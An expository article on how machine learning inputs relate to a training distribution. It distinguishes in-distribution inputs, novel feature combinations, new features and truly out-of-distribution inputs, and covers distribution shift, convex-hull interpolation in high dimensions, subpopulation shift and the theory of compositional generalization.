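# In-distribution, novel-combination, new-feature and truly out-of-distribution inputs in machine learning

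## Training distributions, features and the four classes of input

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. To build an image classifier, developers collect a set of pictures, have people label each one "cat" or "dog", and let a program adjust the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. People then use the model on pictures outside that set, which fall into four classes. An *in-distribution* input resembles the training pictures in its features and in how those features go together. A *novel combination* has only familiar features, but no training example had them together. An input with a *new feature* has a property that no training example had, usually a new style, as when a model trained only on photographs is given a drawing. For a *truly out-of-distribution* input, training gives no basis for a right answer, though researchers disagree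 about what exactly that should mean.

The four classes combine distinctions from several literatures that developed mostly separately, and they are not a standard taxonomy. These literatures are learning theory, which usually assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data; research on compositional generalization (giving correct answers on novel combinations); research on robustness to unseen styles and settings; and research on detecting inputs that a model should refuse. Each has its own vocabulary, and the same word can mean different things in two of them.

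### What a training distribution is

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input x and its right answer y. The training distribution, P, describes the process that produced the training examples. For animal photos, that includes which animals, photographers and cameras were involved, and how often each appears. We can't observe P directly, only the training set, S, which is a finite sample from it.

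The usual argument for trusting a trained model f starts with a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is (for example, 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one). The average loss over the training set S is the empirical risk, R(f; S), and the expected loss over the whole distribution P is the true risk, R(f; P). As the sample grows, the empirical risk converges to the true risk, so a model that does well on a large enough training set will also do well on fresh examples from P. (The convergence has to hold for every function that training might have picked, and most of the work in statistical learning theory goes into proving this.) The argument also needs the test data to follow P, which Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call the no-shift condition: the joint distribution of inputs and answers is the same in training and testing.

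Suppose instead that the test inputs follow some other distribution, Q. Then the risk that matters splits into three parts:

R(f; Q) = R(f; S) + [R(f; P) − R(f; S)] + [R(f; Q) − R(f; P)]

More training examples from P shrink the first bracket but do not, in general, shrink the second, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats as a term added to ordinary finite-sample error.

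How large the second bracket can get depends on *support*, the set of inputs (or of feature combinations) that have non-zero probability under a distribution. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) separates two situations. In one, no input is more than a fixed number κ times as likely in testing as in training. If the right answers stay the same, the test risk is at most κ times the training risk. For example, suppose 1% of the training photographs and 20% of the test photographs are dark, with nothing else changed. Then κ is 20, and a model with a true error rate of 0.1% on the training distribution has an error rate of at most 2% in testing.

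In the other situation, some test inputs have zero probability under P, and no finite κ exists. Two functions that agree on the support of P and disagree outside it have the same training risk, and no amount of training data from P can distinguish them. Something other than the data, such as the model's design or a prior assumption about the problem, must determine which one training produces.

Support is a property of the distribution, not the sample. A new photograph of a cat on a carpet can lie well inside the support even though the training set almost certainly contains no pixel-for-pixel copy of it. When something is absent from the sample, the sample alone doesn't show whether its probability was zero or small but positive.

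### Features and the running example

It is hard to tell from pixels whether an input lies in the support, so researchers describe inputs by their features. A *feature* is a property of an input that a model could use, such as an animal's shape or the background behind it. A *factor of variation* is a property that takes different values across inputs, such as size or colour, and each value counts as a feature. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes distribution shift in terms of these factors, which it calls attributes. It models an image as generated in two steps, first choosing a value for each factor and then producing an image with those values, so that p(values, image) = p(values) × p(image | values). It assumes that training and test data differ only in the first step. One of its test cases is a set of simple shapes that vary in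 colour (red, green or blue) and shape (ellipse, heart or square). Collecting mostly blue ellipses and red hearts changes how often each combination occurs, but not what a red heart looks like.

Only some factors affect the right answer. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish semantic attributes, which determine an image's category, from covariate attributes, which can vary without changing it. These are also called *content features* and *style features*, where style includes background and lighting as well as artistic manner. The split depends on the task, so the background is style for a classifier that sorts cats from dogs but content for one that sorts indoor from outdoor scenes.

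For example, developers might train a cat-or-dog classifier only on photographs. The cats appear indoors and on grass, but the dogs appear only on grass.

| | Indoors | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | in training | in training |
| **Dog** | never in training | in training |

Suppose the developers collected their pictures in a way that gave indoor dogs zero probability, so the empty cell is not an accident of sampling, and that 40% of the pictures show cats indoors, 20% cats on grass and 40% dogs on grass. A rule that looks only at the background ("indoors means cat, grass means dog") gets 80% of the training distribution right, and its mistakes on cats on grass show that it is wrong. But the rule "indoors means cat; on grass, look at the animal" is right on every training picture, as is the rule "look at the animal", and these two rules give different answers only for indoor dogs.

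Four inputs now arrive. Another cat indoors is in-distribution: the animal and the background both occurred in training, and so did the pairing.

A dog indoors is a novel combination. Training covered both dogs and indoor scenes, but the two had zero probability of appearing together. Netanyahu and colleagues call this case "out-of-combination". In their definition, each factor alone stays within the training support, but the joint distribution need not. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) represent the same case as a matrix with four blocks. The training data cover three of the blocks, and they study when the fourth can be inferred from them.

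A pencil sketch of a cat has a new feature because the third factor in the example, the medium, was "photograph" in every training picture. Wiles and colleagues describe a near-equivalent called unseen data shift, where some value of a factor has zero probability in training and positive probability in testing. They also require training to include more than one value of that factor, so that the model has a chance to learn that the factor is irrelevant. The sketch does not meet this condition, but it would if the training pictures had included oil paintings as well as photographs.

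Not every author separates novel combinations from new features. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes "attribute generalization" as the case where training lacks certain attributes entirely, which sounds like a new feature. But its formula sets the probability of the attribute to zero *given the class*. Read literally, the formula also covers the dog indoors, because indoor scenes have zero probability given "dog" even though the training set contains many living rooms.

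The fourth input is a patch of radar noise, stored in the same file format as the photographs. It shows no animal, so neither of the classifier's two labels is correct. Unlike the sketch, which keeps a cat's ears and outline, the noise shares no features with the training pictures that would help tell a cat from a dog. It may therefore count as truly out of distribution, depending on the definition.

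### The class depends on the description

All of these placements depend on the chosen factors, here animal, background and medium, and can change if the list does. Someone who records only the animal and the medium will classify the indoor dog as "photograph of a dog", which is in-distribution. Someone who describes rooms in more detail may notice that the dog is lying on a sofa and that no training picture contained a sofa, which makes it an input with a new feature. The pencil drawing of a cat might move the other way and count as a novel combination if it is described by its small visual parts, because thin dark lines, blank pale areas and cat-shaped outlines all appear in photographs.

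Netanyahu and colleagues turn this freedom of description into a method. Suppose that a model has to learn a function of a single number, that the training inputs range from 0 to 10, and that the test input is 14. The number 14 lies outside the support, but it can also be written as 8 + 6. The starting point 8 and a difference of 6 (between 2 and 8, for instance) both occurred in training, but never together. If the model takes the pair (difference, starting point) as its input instead of the raw number, the out-of-support problem becomes a novel combination. The same input can therefore be described as a new value or as a new combination of old values. Netanyahu and colleagues note that, without further structure in the function, novel combinations may be just as hard as any other out-of-support input.

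The class of an input depends on the list of factors used, and the list people find natural may not match what a given model computes. If a model's internal features do not separate the animal from its surroundings, the model may not represent "dog indoors" as a combination at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no uniquely optimal framing" for distribution shift, and the same is true of sorting inputs into these classes.

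### Covariate, label and semantic shift

The standard terms classify changes between P and Q by what stays fixed. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for each input, P(Y | X), does not. Under *label shift*, the frequency of the classes, P(Y), changes, but the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), does not. Under *semantic shift*, the inputs include classes or meanings that were absent from training. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs.

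Researchers use these terms loosely, especially "semantic shift". *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, requires that the training and test sets share no labels. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as any change in P(Y | X), which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls concept shift. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write "semantic (label) shift", as if semantic shift and label shift were the same, but it is useful to distinguish them. If an animal shelter sends the classifier nine dogs for every cat, and the pictures of each animal look as they did in training, that is label shift, and each picture is still in-distribution.

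These terms cannot replace the four classes, because covariate shift alone covers three of them. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answers do not. If the share of cats on grass rises from 20% to 50%, at the expense of the other two kinds of training picture, that is covariate shift, and all the inputs are in-distribution. If dogs also appear indoors, that is covariate shift with novel combinations, since a dog on a carpet is still a dog. If sketches replace the photographs, that is covariate shift with a new feature. Yang and colleagues list style changes among their examples of covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, placing covariate-shifted inputs outside the training support. That excludes the extra cats on grass but still puts the indoor dog and the sketch under one name.

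A distribution shift relates two whole distributions, while the four classes sort single inputs, so one shifted test set can contain several classes. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) divides three alternative test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into examples inside and outside ImageNet's estimated support. In ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings, 162 examples fell inside and 50,727 outside. In ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, 588 fell inside and 29,412 outside. In ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs, 1,920 fell inside and 8,080 outside. The ImageNet-V2 split calls for some caution, because the paper also reports that the two groups are hard to tell apart by eye. Either the estimate reflects differences that people miss, or it misclassifies many ordinary photographs.

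The definition of covariate shift requires P(Y | X) to stay the same. For an input with zero probability in training, the training data do not determine P(Y | X), so the claim that it stays the same is an assumption about the world. That assumption is safe for a dog on a carpet, but it may not be in other cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the most common mistake in the area is naming the shift without checking whether the part that is supposed to stay stable does so.

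### Answering and flagging

Two research programmes with different goals use the phrase "out of distribution" (OOD). *OOD generalization* means answering correctly on inputs from outside the training distribution. *OOD detection* means flagging such inputs, whether or not the model would have answered them correctly. A model that generalizes would label the pencil sketch "cat". A detector that reacts to any departure from the training photographs would flag the sketch, and if the flag leads to a rejection, the correct answer is discarded. The radar noise has no correct label, so flagging it is the only useful response.

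Most work on detection avoids the conflict by targeting semantic shift. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that should reject a selfie instead of assigning it to a category of dish, and they report that most of the field takes "out of distribution" to mean "outside the known labels". Under that definition, a detector isn't meant to flag a dog indoors. Wang and colleagues want both kinds of warning. In their example, a driving system that learned to recognize cars by day needs one flag for a bicycle, which is an unknown category, and another for nightfall, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop.

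Which inputs a detector should flag therefore depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Yang and colleagues allow for this in a second definition of detection, as picking out the inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". In medical image classification, they note, developers may want a model to answer only on inputs that match its training distribution exactly. A hospital with that policy would have its classifier abstain on every scan from a machine absent from its training data, including scans it would have classified correctly.

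## In-distribution inputs and rare cases

A test set is in-distribution if it comes from the same process as the training set, but the term is less clear for a single input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the definition common in work on detectors: the in-distribution domain contains every input drawn from the training distribution. But whether an input was drawn from that distribution depends on how it was produced. If the training process and another process could both have produced the same photograph of a cat, nobody can tell from the photograph which one did.

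A definition for single inputs must instead use a property of the input. It could require that the input lies in the support, that similar inputs are frequent enough in training, or that the input is close to training examples. These three definitions usually classify ordinary inputs the same way, so a rare input is a more useful test. Suppose, as before, that 1% of the training photographs are dark, and the model receives a new dark photograph of a cat.

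If in-distribution means within the support of the training distribution, the dark photograph is in-distribution, even if only one training photograph in a million is dark. Being in-distribution therefore does not guarantee that the model will be accurate on an input. It is also hard to check whether an input is in-distribution, since a finite training set can miss a rare feature.

If frequency determines whether a photograph is in-distribution, someone has to choose a threshold, and the answer also depends on how finely they describe the photograph. Dark photographs make up 1% of the training distribution, but dark photographs of tabby cats on blue sofas are much rarer. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) models groups as the 2^N combinations of N yes-or-no attributes. Twenty attributes give more than a million groups, so a training set of a million pictures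 would average less than one picture per group.

Probability density (probability per unit of the space around an input) doesn't require choosing groups, but it depends on the units. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every value is equally likely, so 0.01 and 0.64 have the same density. If someone records the square root of brightness instead, the density at the brighter value becomes eight times that at the darker one, even though the photographs are the same. Detectors that flag inputs with a low estimated density have the same problem.

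Judging an input by its closeness to training examples requires a measure of distance. The obvious one compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Dividing every brightness value by ten also divides the distances between pictures by ten, so darkened photographs of a cat and a dog are ten times closer together than the daylight originals. A dark photograph easily counts as close to training examples, but those examples include dark photographs of dogs as well as cats.

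### The convex hull in high dimensions

One way to define closeness without a threshold is to count an input as familiar if it lies between the training examples. For single numbers, this means between the smallest and the largest. For pictures, it means in the *convex hull* of the training set. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) defines a convex combination of training points x₁, …, x_N as a weighted sum α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N in which every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. The convex hull is the set of all such combinations. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting inside the hull is *interpolation*, and most authors call predicting outside it *extrapolation*.

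Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, since each pixel has three colour values. The paper therefore rejects the assumption, held by many researchers, that neural networks work well because they interpolate and get worse when they extrapolate.

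A point lies outside the hull exactly when it is more extreme than every training point in some direction. One dimension has only two directions, and a new number from the same distribution as N training numbers is a new maximum or minimum with probability 2/(N + 1). Each further dimension adds directions in which a new point can be the most extreme. With 1,000 training points and 3,072 independent dimensions, the chance that a new point falls within the training range on every axis is only about 0.2%, and to lie in the hull it must also fall within the training range in every slanted direction.

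*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains the same effect by noting that most of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. New points therefore tend to fall outside the convex hull of a finite sample, even when training and test data share a distribution.

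Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem by Bárány and Füredi on how many data points interpolation would require. Suppose N points, plus one more, are drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that the extra point falls inside the convex hull of the other N tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem concerns the limit of large d.

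The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Real images vary in a fairly small number of ways, such as pose and lighting, so they may lie on or near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. But even a one-dimensional curve can bend through a great many dimensions, so data on a manifold may still need a very large number of samples. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data. When the data lay on a single curve that bent through more and more dimensions, the number of samples needed still grew exponentially. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, enlarging the space around it made no difference.

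They then used real pictures from three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour pictures) and ImageNet. They varied the number of dimensions, up to 147, by cutting out the centre of each picture or shrinking the whole picture. The share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as they added dimensions, and was negligible long before the pictures reached their full size.

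The hull of raw pixels is therefore a poor boundary for "in-distribution". Nearly every ordinary test photograph falls outside it, including those that models label correctly. Some strange pictures fall inside, such as the pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph from the training set, which looks like a double exposure and may have zero probability under the training distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), which uses the hull to tell interpolation from extrapolation, reports that the test becomes useless when there are more dimensions than examples. None of this shows that networks do well far from their training data, because a test photograph can lie outside the hull and still be very similar to the training photographs in every way that matters.

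### Distance in learned features

A neural network turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers, its learned features, before its last layer chooses an answer. Distances between these lists often reflect the content of images better than pixel distances do. In *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) studied a 64-dimensional feature space learned by a ResNet, a common type of image network, and found that two images can be close in pixels but far apart in features, or the reverse.

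Test images can still lie outside the hull of the training images when the space is changed, as they did in Yousefzadeh's 64 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues randomly picked some of the 512 learned features of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but only 26% did with 20 features and 1% with 30. When they instead reduced the raw pixels to 30 numbers with a random linear map, 22% of the test images lay inside the hull, so learned features made interpolation rarer in this comparison.

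A better reply is that the relevant kind of interpolation follows the manifold instead of straight lines between examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) attributes this suggestion to François Chollet. Take one photograph of a cat facing left and another of the same cat facing right. Averaging their pixels produces a ghostly cat with two heads, but a path along the manifold passes through pictures of the cat turning its head. On this account, training flattens the manifold, so that a picture halfway along the path ends up roughly halfway between the two photographs in feature space. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, in that most predictions extrapolate from the convex hull and most also come close to interpolating on the manifold.

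That is a plausible explanation of why networks succeed, but it is hard to use as a test because nobody can write down the manifold of cat photographs. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) offers a test that is easier to apply. It defines interpolation in the learned feature space and replaces the hull's sharp boundary with a graded measure, on the grounds that a prediction just outside the hull may still be trustworthy.

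The same input can also lie inside the hull of the training data in one representation and outside it in another. Freeborn describes an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to copy its input, using only even numbers as examples. The network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so copying it looks like interpolation. In binary, 7 lies outside the hull because it ends in 1, and every number in the training data ends in 0.

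Learned features are also specific to one model. Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier has learned to label anything indoors "cat" and keeps little information about the animal in such pictures. In its feature space, an indoor dog will then lie among the indoor cats, close to thousands of training examples, and the classifier will label it "cat". Closeness in feature space therefore shows that the model processes an input like familiar ones, but not that the input is familiar.

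Support over a stated list of features is the most workable of the three definitions. Frequency and closeness are still worth measuring, because frequency affects how well a model learns a case, and closeness gives some evidence of whether an unfamiliar-looking input lies in the support.

### Rare groups and shifts in frequency

With this definition, a model can do badly on in-distribution inputs, and its average score may not show it. In the earlier example, the share of dark photographs rises from 1% to 20%. If the classifier mislabels 10% of dark photographs and none of the others, its error rises from 0.1% (0.01 × 10%) to 2% (0.20 × 10%), the most that an initial error of 0.1% can reach under this shift. Its accuracy on each kind of photograph stays the same, and every test input is still inside the support.

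Researchers call this *subpopulation shift*. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) write the training distribution as a mixture of K groups, P = π₁P₁ + … + π_K P_K, where P_k is the distribution of inputs and answers within group k and π_k is the group's share. The test distribution contains the same groups in different shares. The error on any mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the error on the worst group. In the example of the dark photographs, that limit is 10%, reached when every test photograph is dark. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy because it is a lower bound on accuracy however the shares change.

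The shares also distinguish two kinds of shift. If every group in the test distribution had a positive share in training, only the frequencies have shifted, but if any of those groups had a share of zero in training, the support has shifted. Yang and colleagues call both "subpopulation shift" in *Change is Hard*, and their benchmark contains both. The smallest group in Waterbirds, which pairs water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures (1.2%). In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the smallest group has 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%), while in NICO++ the smallest group has no training pictures.

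A model may do poorly on rare cases because it had too few examples to learn from. It may also do poorly because, as *ProME* (2026) points out, the features that predict the answer for the majority can fail to predict it for the rare group, so a rule that works well on average fails there.

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, a model's answers for rare groups drew mainly on examples from other groups. The model was TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. Given a new row, TabPFN distributes a total weight of 1 over the labelled training rows, and the probability of each answer is the total weight on rows with that answer. Two common groups each made up 45% of the training data, and two rare groups each made up 5%. In testing, each group made up 25%, and nothing changed within the groups. Accuracy averaged about 66% over the four groups, but was about 31% on the worst one. Training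 rows from the same group received 97% of the weight for a typical test row from a common group, but only 23% for one from a rare group.

Kim and colleagues then retrained only the part of the network that adjusts these weights, 0.016% of its parameters, to improve performance on the worst-performing of several groups they had estimated by clustering. The typical weight on a small group's own rows rose from 23% to 56%, and worst-group accuracy improved. They added no training rows, so the problem was at least partly that the model had made poor use of the rare examples it already had. This remedy can't be used when the support shifts, because there are no examples of the missing group to reweight.

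### The weight ratio and where it reaches zero

How much more data does a model need if some test inputs were rare in training? Learning theory has an answer for the case without a shift, and Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend it. Suppose that training chooses from a class H of yes-or-no rules, that one rule in H is always right, and that the chosen rule makes no mistakes on the training set. To have an error of at most ε on new inputs from the same distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

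m ≥ (C · VC(H) / ε) · log(1/(δε))

training examples. C is a constant, and VC(H) is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is.

To allow for a shift from P to Q, Aaronson and colleagues use the *weight ratio*. Consider every set of inputs E that has a probability of at least ε in testing, and compare its probability in training with its probability in testing:

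ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all E with Q(E) ≥ ε

The smallest ratio (strictly, the infimum) lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when P and Q are the same. In the dark-photograph example, the set of dark photographs gives the smallest ratio, 1%/20% = 1/20, for any ε up to 20%.

They prove that the same guarantee holds on the test distribution if ε is replaced by ε · ρ(ε) in the formula for m. The proof is short. Suppose a rule is wrong on at least a share ε of the test inputs. By the definition of the ratio, the inputs it gets wrong have a probability of at least ε · ρ(ε) in training. A large enough training set will almost certainly contain one of these inputs, and the rule will be ruled out for getting it wrong. For the dark photographs, with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 28 times as many examples as without the shift (a factor of 20 comes from the ratio and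 the rest from the logarithm).

The direction of this result is more useful than its numbers. Aaronson and colleagues note that bounds of this type don't explain the success of modern deep networks, which are far too flexible for the amount of data they train on.

A few unfamiliar inputs lower the ratio only slightly. If one test picture in a thousand is a sketch and training contained none, no finite κ exists for the earlier bound. But ρ(1%) falls only from 0.05 to 0.045, because a model that gets every sketch wrong uses only a tenth of its permitted errors. Once sketches make up 1% of the test pictures, ρ(1%) is zero and the theorem no longer applies.

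The guarantee weakens as indoor dogs become rarer in training. If they are 5% of the test pictures and 1% of the training distribution, their ratio is 1/5. At 0.1% the ratio is 1/50, and at 0.01% it is 1/500. Each tenfold drop multiplies the required number of examples by a little more than ten, and at zero no number of examples is enough. For a training set of fixed size, the change at zero is less abrupt. If indoor dogs have a probability of 0.01%, a set of 10,000 pictures has about a 37% chance of containing none. Indoor dogs would then still be in-distribution by definition, but the model would have had no examples of them to learn from.

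A ratio of zero removes the guarantee, but the model may still succeed. Of the two rules that fit every cat-and-dog training picture, "look at the animal" labels all indoor dogs correctly, and the other mislabels them all. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves out most of the cases that matter in practice, and they prove another for rules that depend on only a few features. The ratio is zero for the indoor dog, the sketch and the radar noise alike, so predicting how a model will handle each requires assumptions about which rule it has learned.

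## Why new combinations of known features can be handled well

Under some assumptions about the task, the model and the training data, the cat-or-dog classifier is guaranteed to label an indoor dog correctly, even though training included none. These assumptions rely on "dog" and "indoors" both having occurred in training, whereas the sketch and the radar noise have features that did not occur there.

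Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, define the problem through the marginal distribution of each factor, which gives the probability of each value regardless of the other factors. If the factors are z₁, …, z_K, the training distribution P has *compositional support* with respect to the test distribution Q when

supp P(z_k) = supp Q(z_k) for every factor k,

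where supp stands for the support. The condition does not restrict which values occur together. If training lacks some value of a factor, Wiedemer and colleagues treat the problem as interpolation or extrapolation, depending on whether the gap lies in the middle of the factor's range or at one end.

A construction in *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a matching definition for single inputs. The construction is the set of all possible combinations of the values that each factor took in training (their Cartesian product). A novel combination, such as the indoor dog, is in this set but outside the training support.

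The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of individual values. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) uses a version of dSprites, a collection of images of simple shapes, with six factors: colour, shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. These factors have 49 values in total, which can be combined in 180,000 ways. Ten images are enough to show every value at least once, leaving 179,990 combinations unseen.

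### Three premises

The argument that a model can handle these combinations has three premises, one each about the task, the model and the training data.

The premise about the task is that each feature contributes separately to the right answer, and a fixed rule combines the contributions. The answer for an unseen combination then follows from the answers for seen ones. Suppose instead that the classifier has to predict whether house rules allow the animal to be where it is, and that the rules ban dogs from the house. No training picture shows a dog in the house, so the right answer for every one is "allowed", and the pictures contain no evidence of the ban.

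The argument assumes that the model represents the features separately, so that what it learned about dogs on grass also applies to dogs indoors. Separable answers do not ensure this. For example, a model that follows the rule "indoors means cat; on grass, look at the animal" would recognize dogs only on grass.

The training data must also include each feature in enough different contexts for training to attribute an effect to the right feature. If every cat were pictured indoors and every dog on grass, the pictures would include both animals and both backgrounds, but a model could not learn from them whether the label depends on the animal or the background.

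### The additive case

The simplest separable rule is addition. Suppose that the right answer is a number that depends on two features, a and b, each of which can be 0 or 1, and that training covers three of the four cells:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 1 | 4 |
| **a = 1** | 3 | unseen |

If the answer is additive, it has the form f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). Changing a from 0 to 1 adds g(1) − g(0), which does not depend on b. The left column shows that this change adds 3 − 1 = 2, so the missing answer is 4 + 2 = 6. In general,

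f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6.

The data do not determine g and h individually. For example, g(0) could be 0 and h(0) could be 1, or the other way round. But the unseen answer is 6 in either case, because any constant added to g must be subtracted from h.

The prediction for the missing cell depends on additivity. Every function that fits the three training cells can be written as 1 + 2a + 3b + c·ab for some number c. The product ab is zero in all three cells, so they give no information about c. Assuming additivity means assuming that c is zero. If the contributions multiply instead, the missing answer is 3 × 4 / 1 = 12. Both rules are separable and fit the training data, so a model also needs to combine the contributions in the right way.

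Training doesn't cover enough contexts if it includes every value of each feature but always pairs each value with the same partner. Suppose that training in the example covers only (0, 0), with answer 1, and (1, 1), with answer 6. Changing both features adds 5, which could be 2 from a and 3 from b, or 5 from a and nothing from b. The answer for (1, 0) would be 3 in the first case and 6 in the second, and the training data fit both.

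When the two features have more values, we can draw each value as a point and join two points with a line whenever training contains that pair. If the lines connect all the points into a single network, the training answers determine an additive function on every combination. For k features with n values each, Uselis and colleagues show that recovering all the contributions takes at least 1 + k(n − 1) suitably chosen combinations. For their version of dSprites, the same way of counting gives a minimum of 44 out of 180,000 combinations.

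A single missing link can therefore make many answers unavailable. Rydel's *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial worlds made of entities and relations. The model gives each entity a position and each relation a displacement, like "one street north" or "one street east" on a map. In these worlds, following relation x and then relation y always leads to the same place as following relation z, so the displacements should satisfy z = x + y. Rydel proves that the training facts determine such a law exactly when adding and subtracting multiples of those facts produces it, as in the calculation 3 + 4 − 1 above.

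In one of Rydel's experiments, the networks saw facts about all three relations, but no z fact joined the two ends of a path they had seen, so the data did not determine the law. Rydel then added one z fact that joined two such ends. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks of three different depths answered 77%, 100% and 100% of the withheld z facts correctly. Copies trained for as long without the extra fact answered 11%, 3% and 3% correctly.

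The training data can also determine a law long before a network learns it. In another experiment, the simplest networks had enough facts to determine all 16 laws from the start, but the median time to learn a law ranged from 4,000 to about 21,000 passes. The worlds were additive by design and the networks were linear, so these results show what happens when an additive model fits the task. They don't show how often real tasks are additive.

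### Parts that combine by a known rule

Dong and Ma worked on a more general theory of additive models in 2022. Wiedemer and colleagues call this work a first step, and note that its results depend on specific distributions and do not cover vector outputs or arbitrary nonlinear ways of combining the parts.

Their own theory allows many other ways of combining the parts, provided that the model has the right one built in. They describe the process that produces the data in two steps:

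f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each component function φ_k turns the properties of one component into an intermediate result, and the composition function C combines the results. The main example is a picture of two sprites, simple figures that each have a position, shape, size and colour. The component functions draw each sprite on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other. Most of the complexity is in the drawing, while C is a simple operation on pixels.

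As Wiedemer and colleagues point out, any function can be written in this form if C computes the whole function and the component functions return their inputs unchanged. The theorem therefore assumes that the model and the true process share the same C, so the model has to learn only the component functions. It also assumes that the functions are smooth enough, that the model's component functions are correct for at least one training input, and that the training distribution has both compositional support and *sufficient support*. Under these assumptions, a model that matches the true process on the training distribution also matches it on every new combination.

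Sufficient support makes "enough different contexts" precise, and what it requires depends on C. Suppose the two sprites are in nearly the same place in every training picture. The front sprite then hides most of the back one, and more pictures like these would not show what the hidden part looks like. Training needs several pictures with the same back sprite and the front sprite in different places, so that each pixel of the back sprite is visible at least once. Formally, for every value of a component, every dimension of its intermediate result must have a traceable effect on the output somewhere in the training data. If C is simple addition, nothing is hidden, so the condition is much easier to meet.

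The proof extends the reasoning of the additive example to continuous properties. When one sprite moves slightly, the change in the picture shows how that sprite's component function changes. Adding up these small changes from a known starting point recovers the whole function. The model does not need to be given the changes directly, because matching the training pictures is enough.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with training pictures in which one sprite varied while the other kept a fixed base appearance. The test pictures combined the sprites freely. An ordinary network, given the sprites' properties, learned to draw the training pictures almost perfectly but failed on the new pairs. A second network, which had a separate part for each sprite and a fixed rule for laying one over the other, generalized to the new pairs. The two networks had about the same number of parameters, so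 size does not explain the difference.

The network in the experiment has two advantages over the cat-or-dog classifier. The designers supplied the composition function, and the network received each sprite's properties as separate inputs. An image classifier receives only pixels and has to learn to extract the features from them.

### What separate representation requires

Uselis and colleagues assume that a model succeeds on new combinations and ask what this implies about its internal features. They call a picture's list of learned features its *embedding*, and the network that produces it the encoder. For each concept, their word for a factor, a *readout* scores each possible value with a weighted sum of these features, and the value with the highest score is the answer. Most neural classifiers end with a step like this. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can also work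 this way, with the weights for "cat" coming from its embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat".

They set three requirements. *Divisibility* means that every combination of concept values has a region of the embedding space where the readout outputs exactly that combination. *Transferability* means that a readout trained on any permitted training set classifies every combination correctly. *Stability* means that readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to the same input.

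Suppose that there are k yes-or-no concepts, and that gradient descent (the standard training method) fits the readout with the usual loss for classification. Uselis and colleagues prove that a model can meet all three requirements only if the embedding is a sum with one part for each concept:

z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k),

where c_i is the value of concept i. They call this *linear factorization*. The shift that results from changing one concept, u_i(1) − u_i(0), must also be orthogonal (at right angles) to the shift from changing any other.

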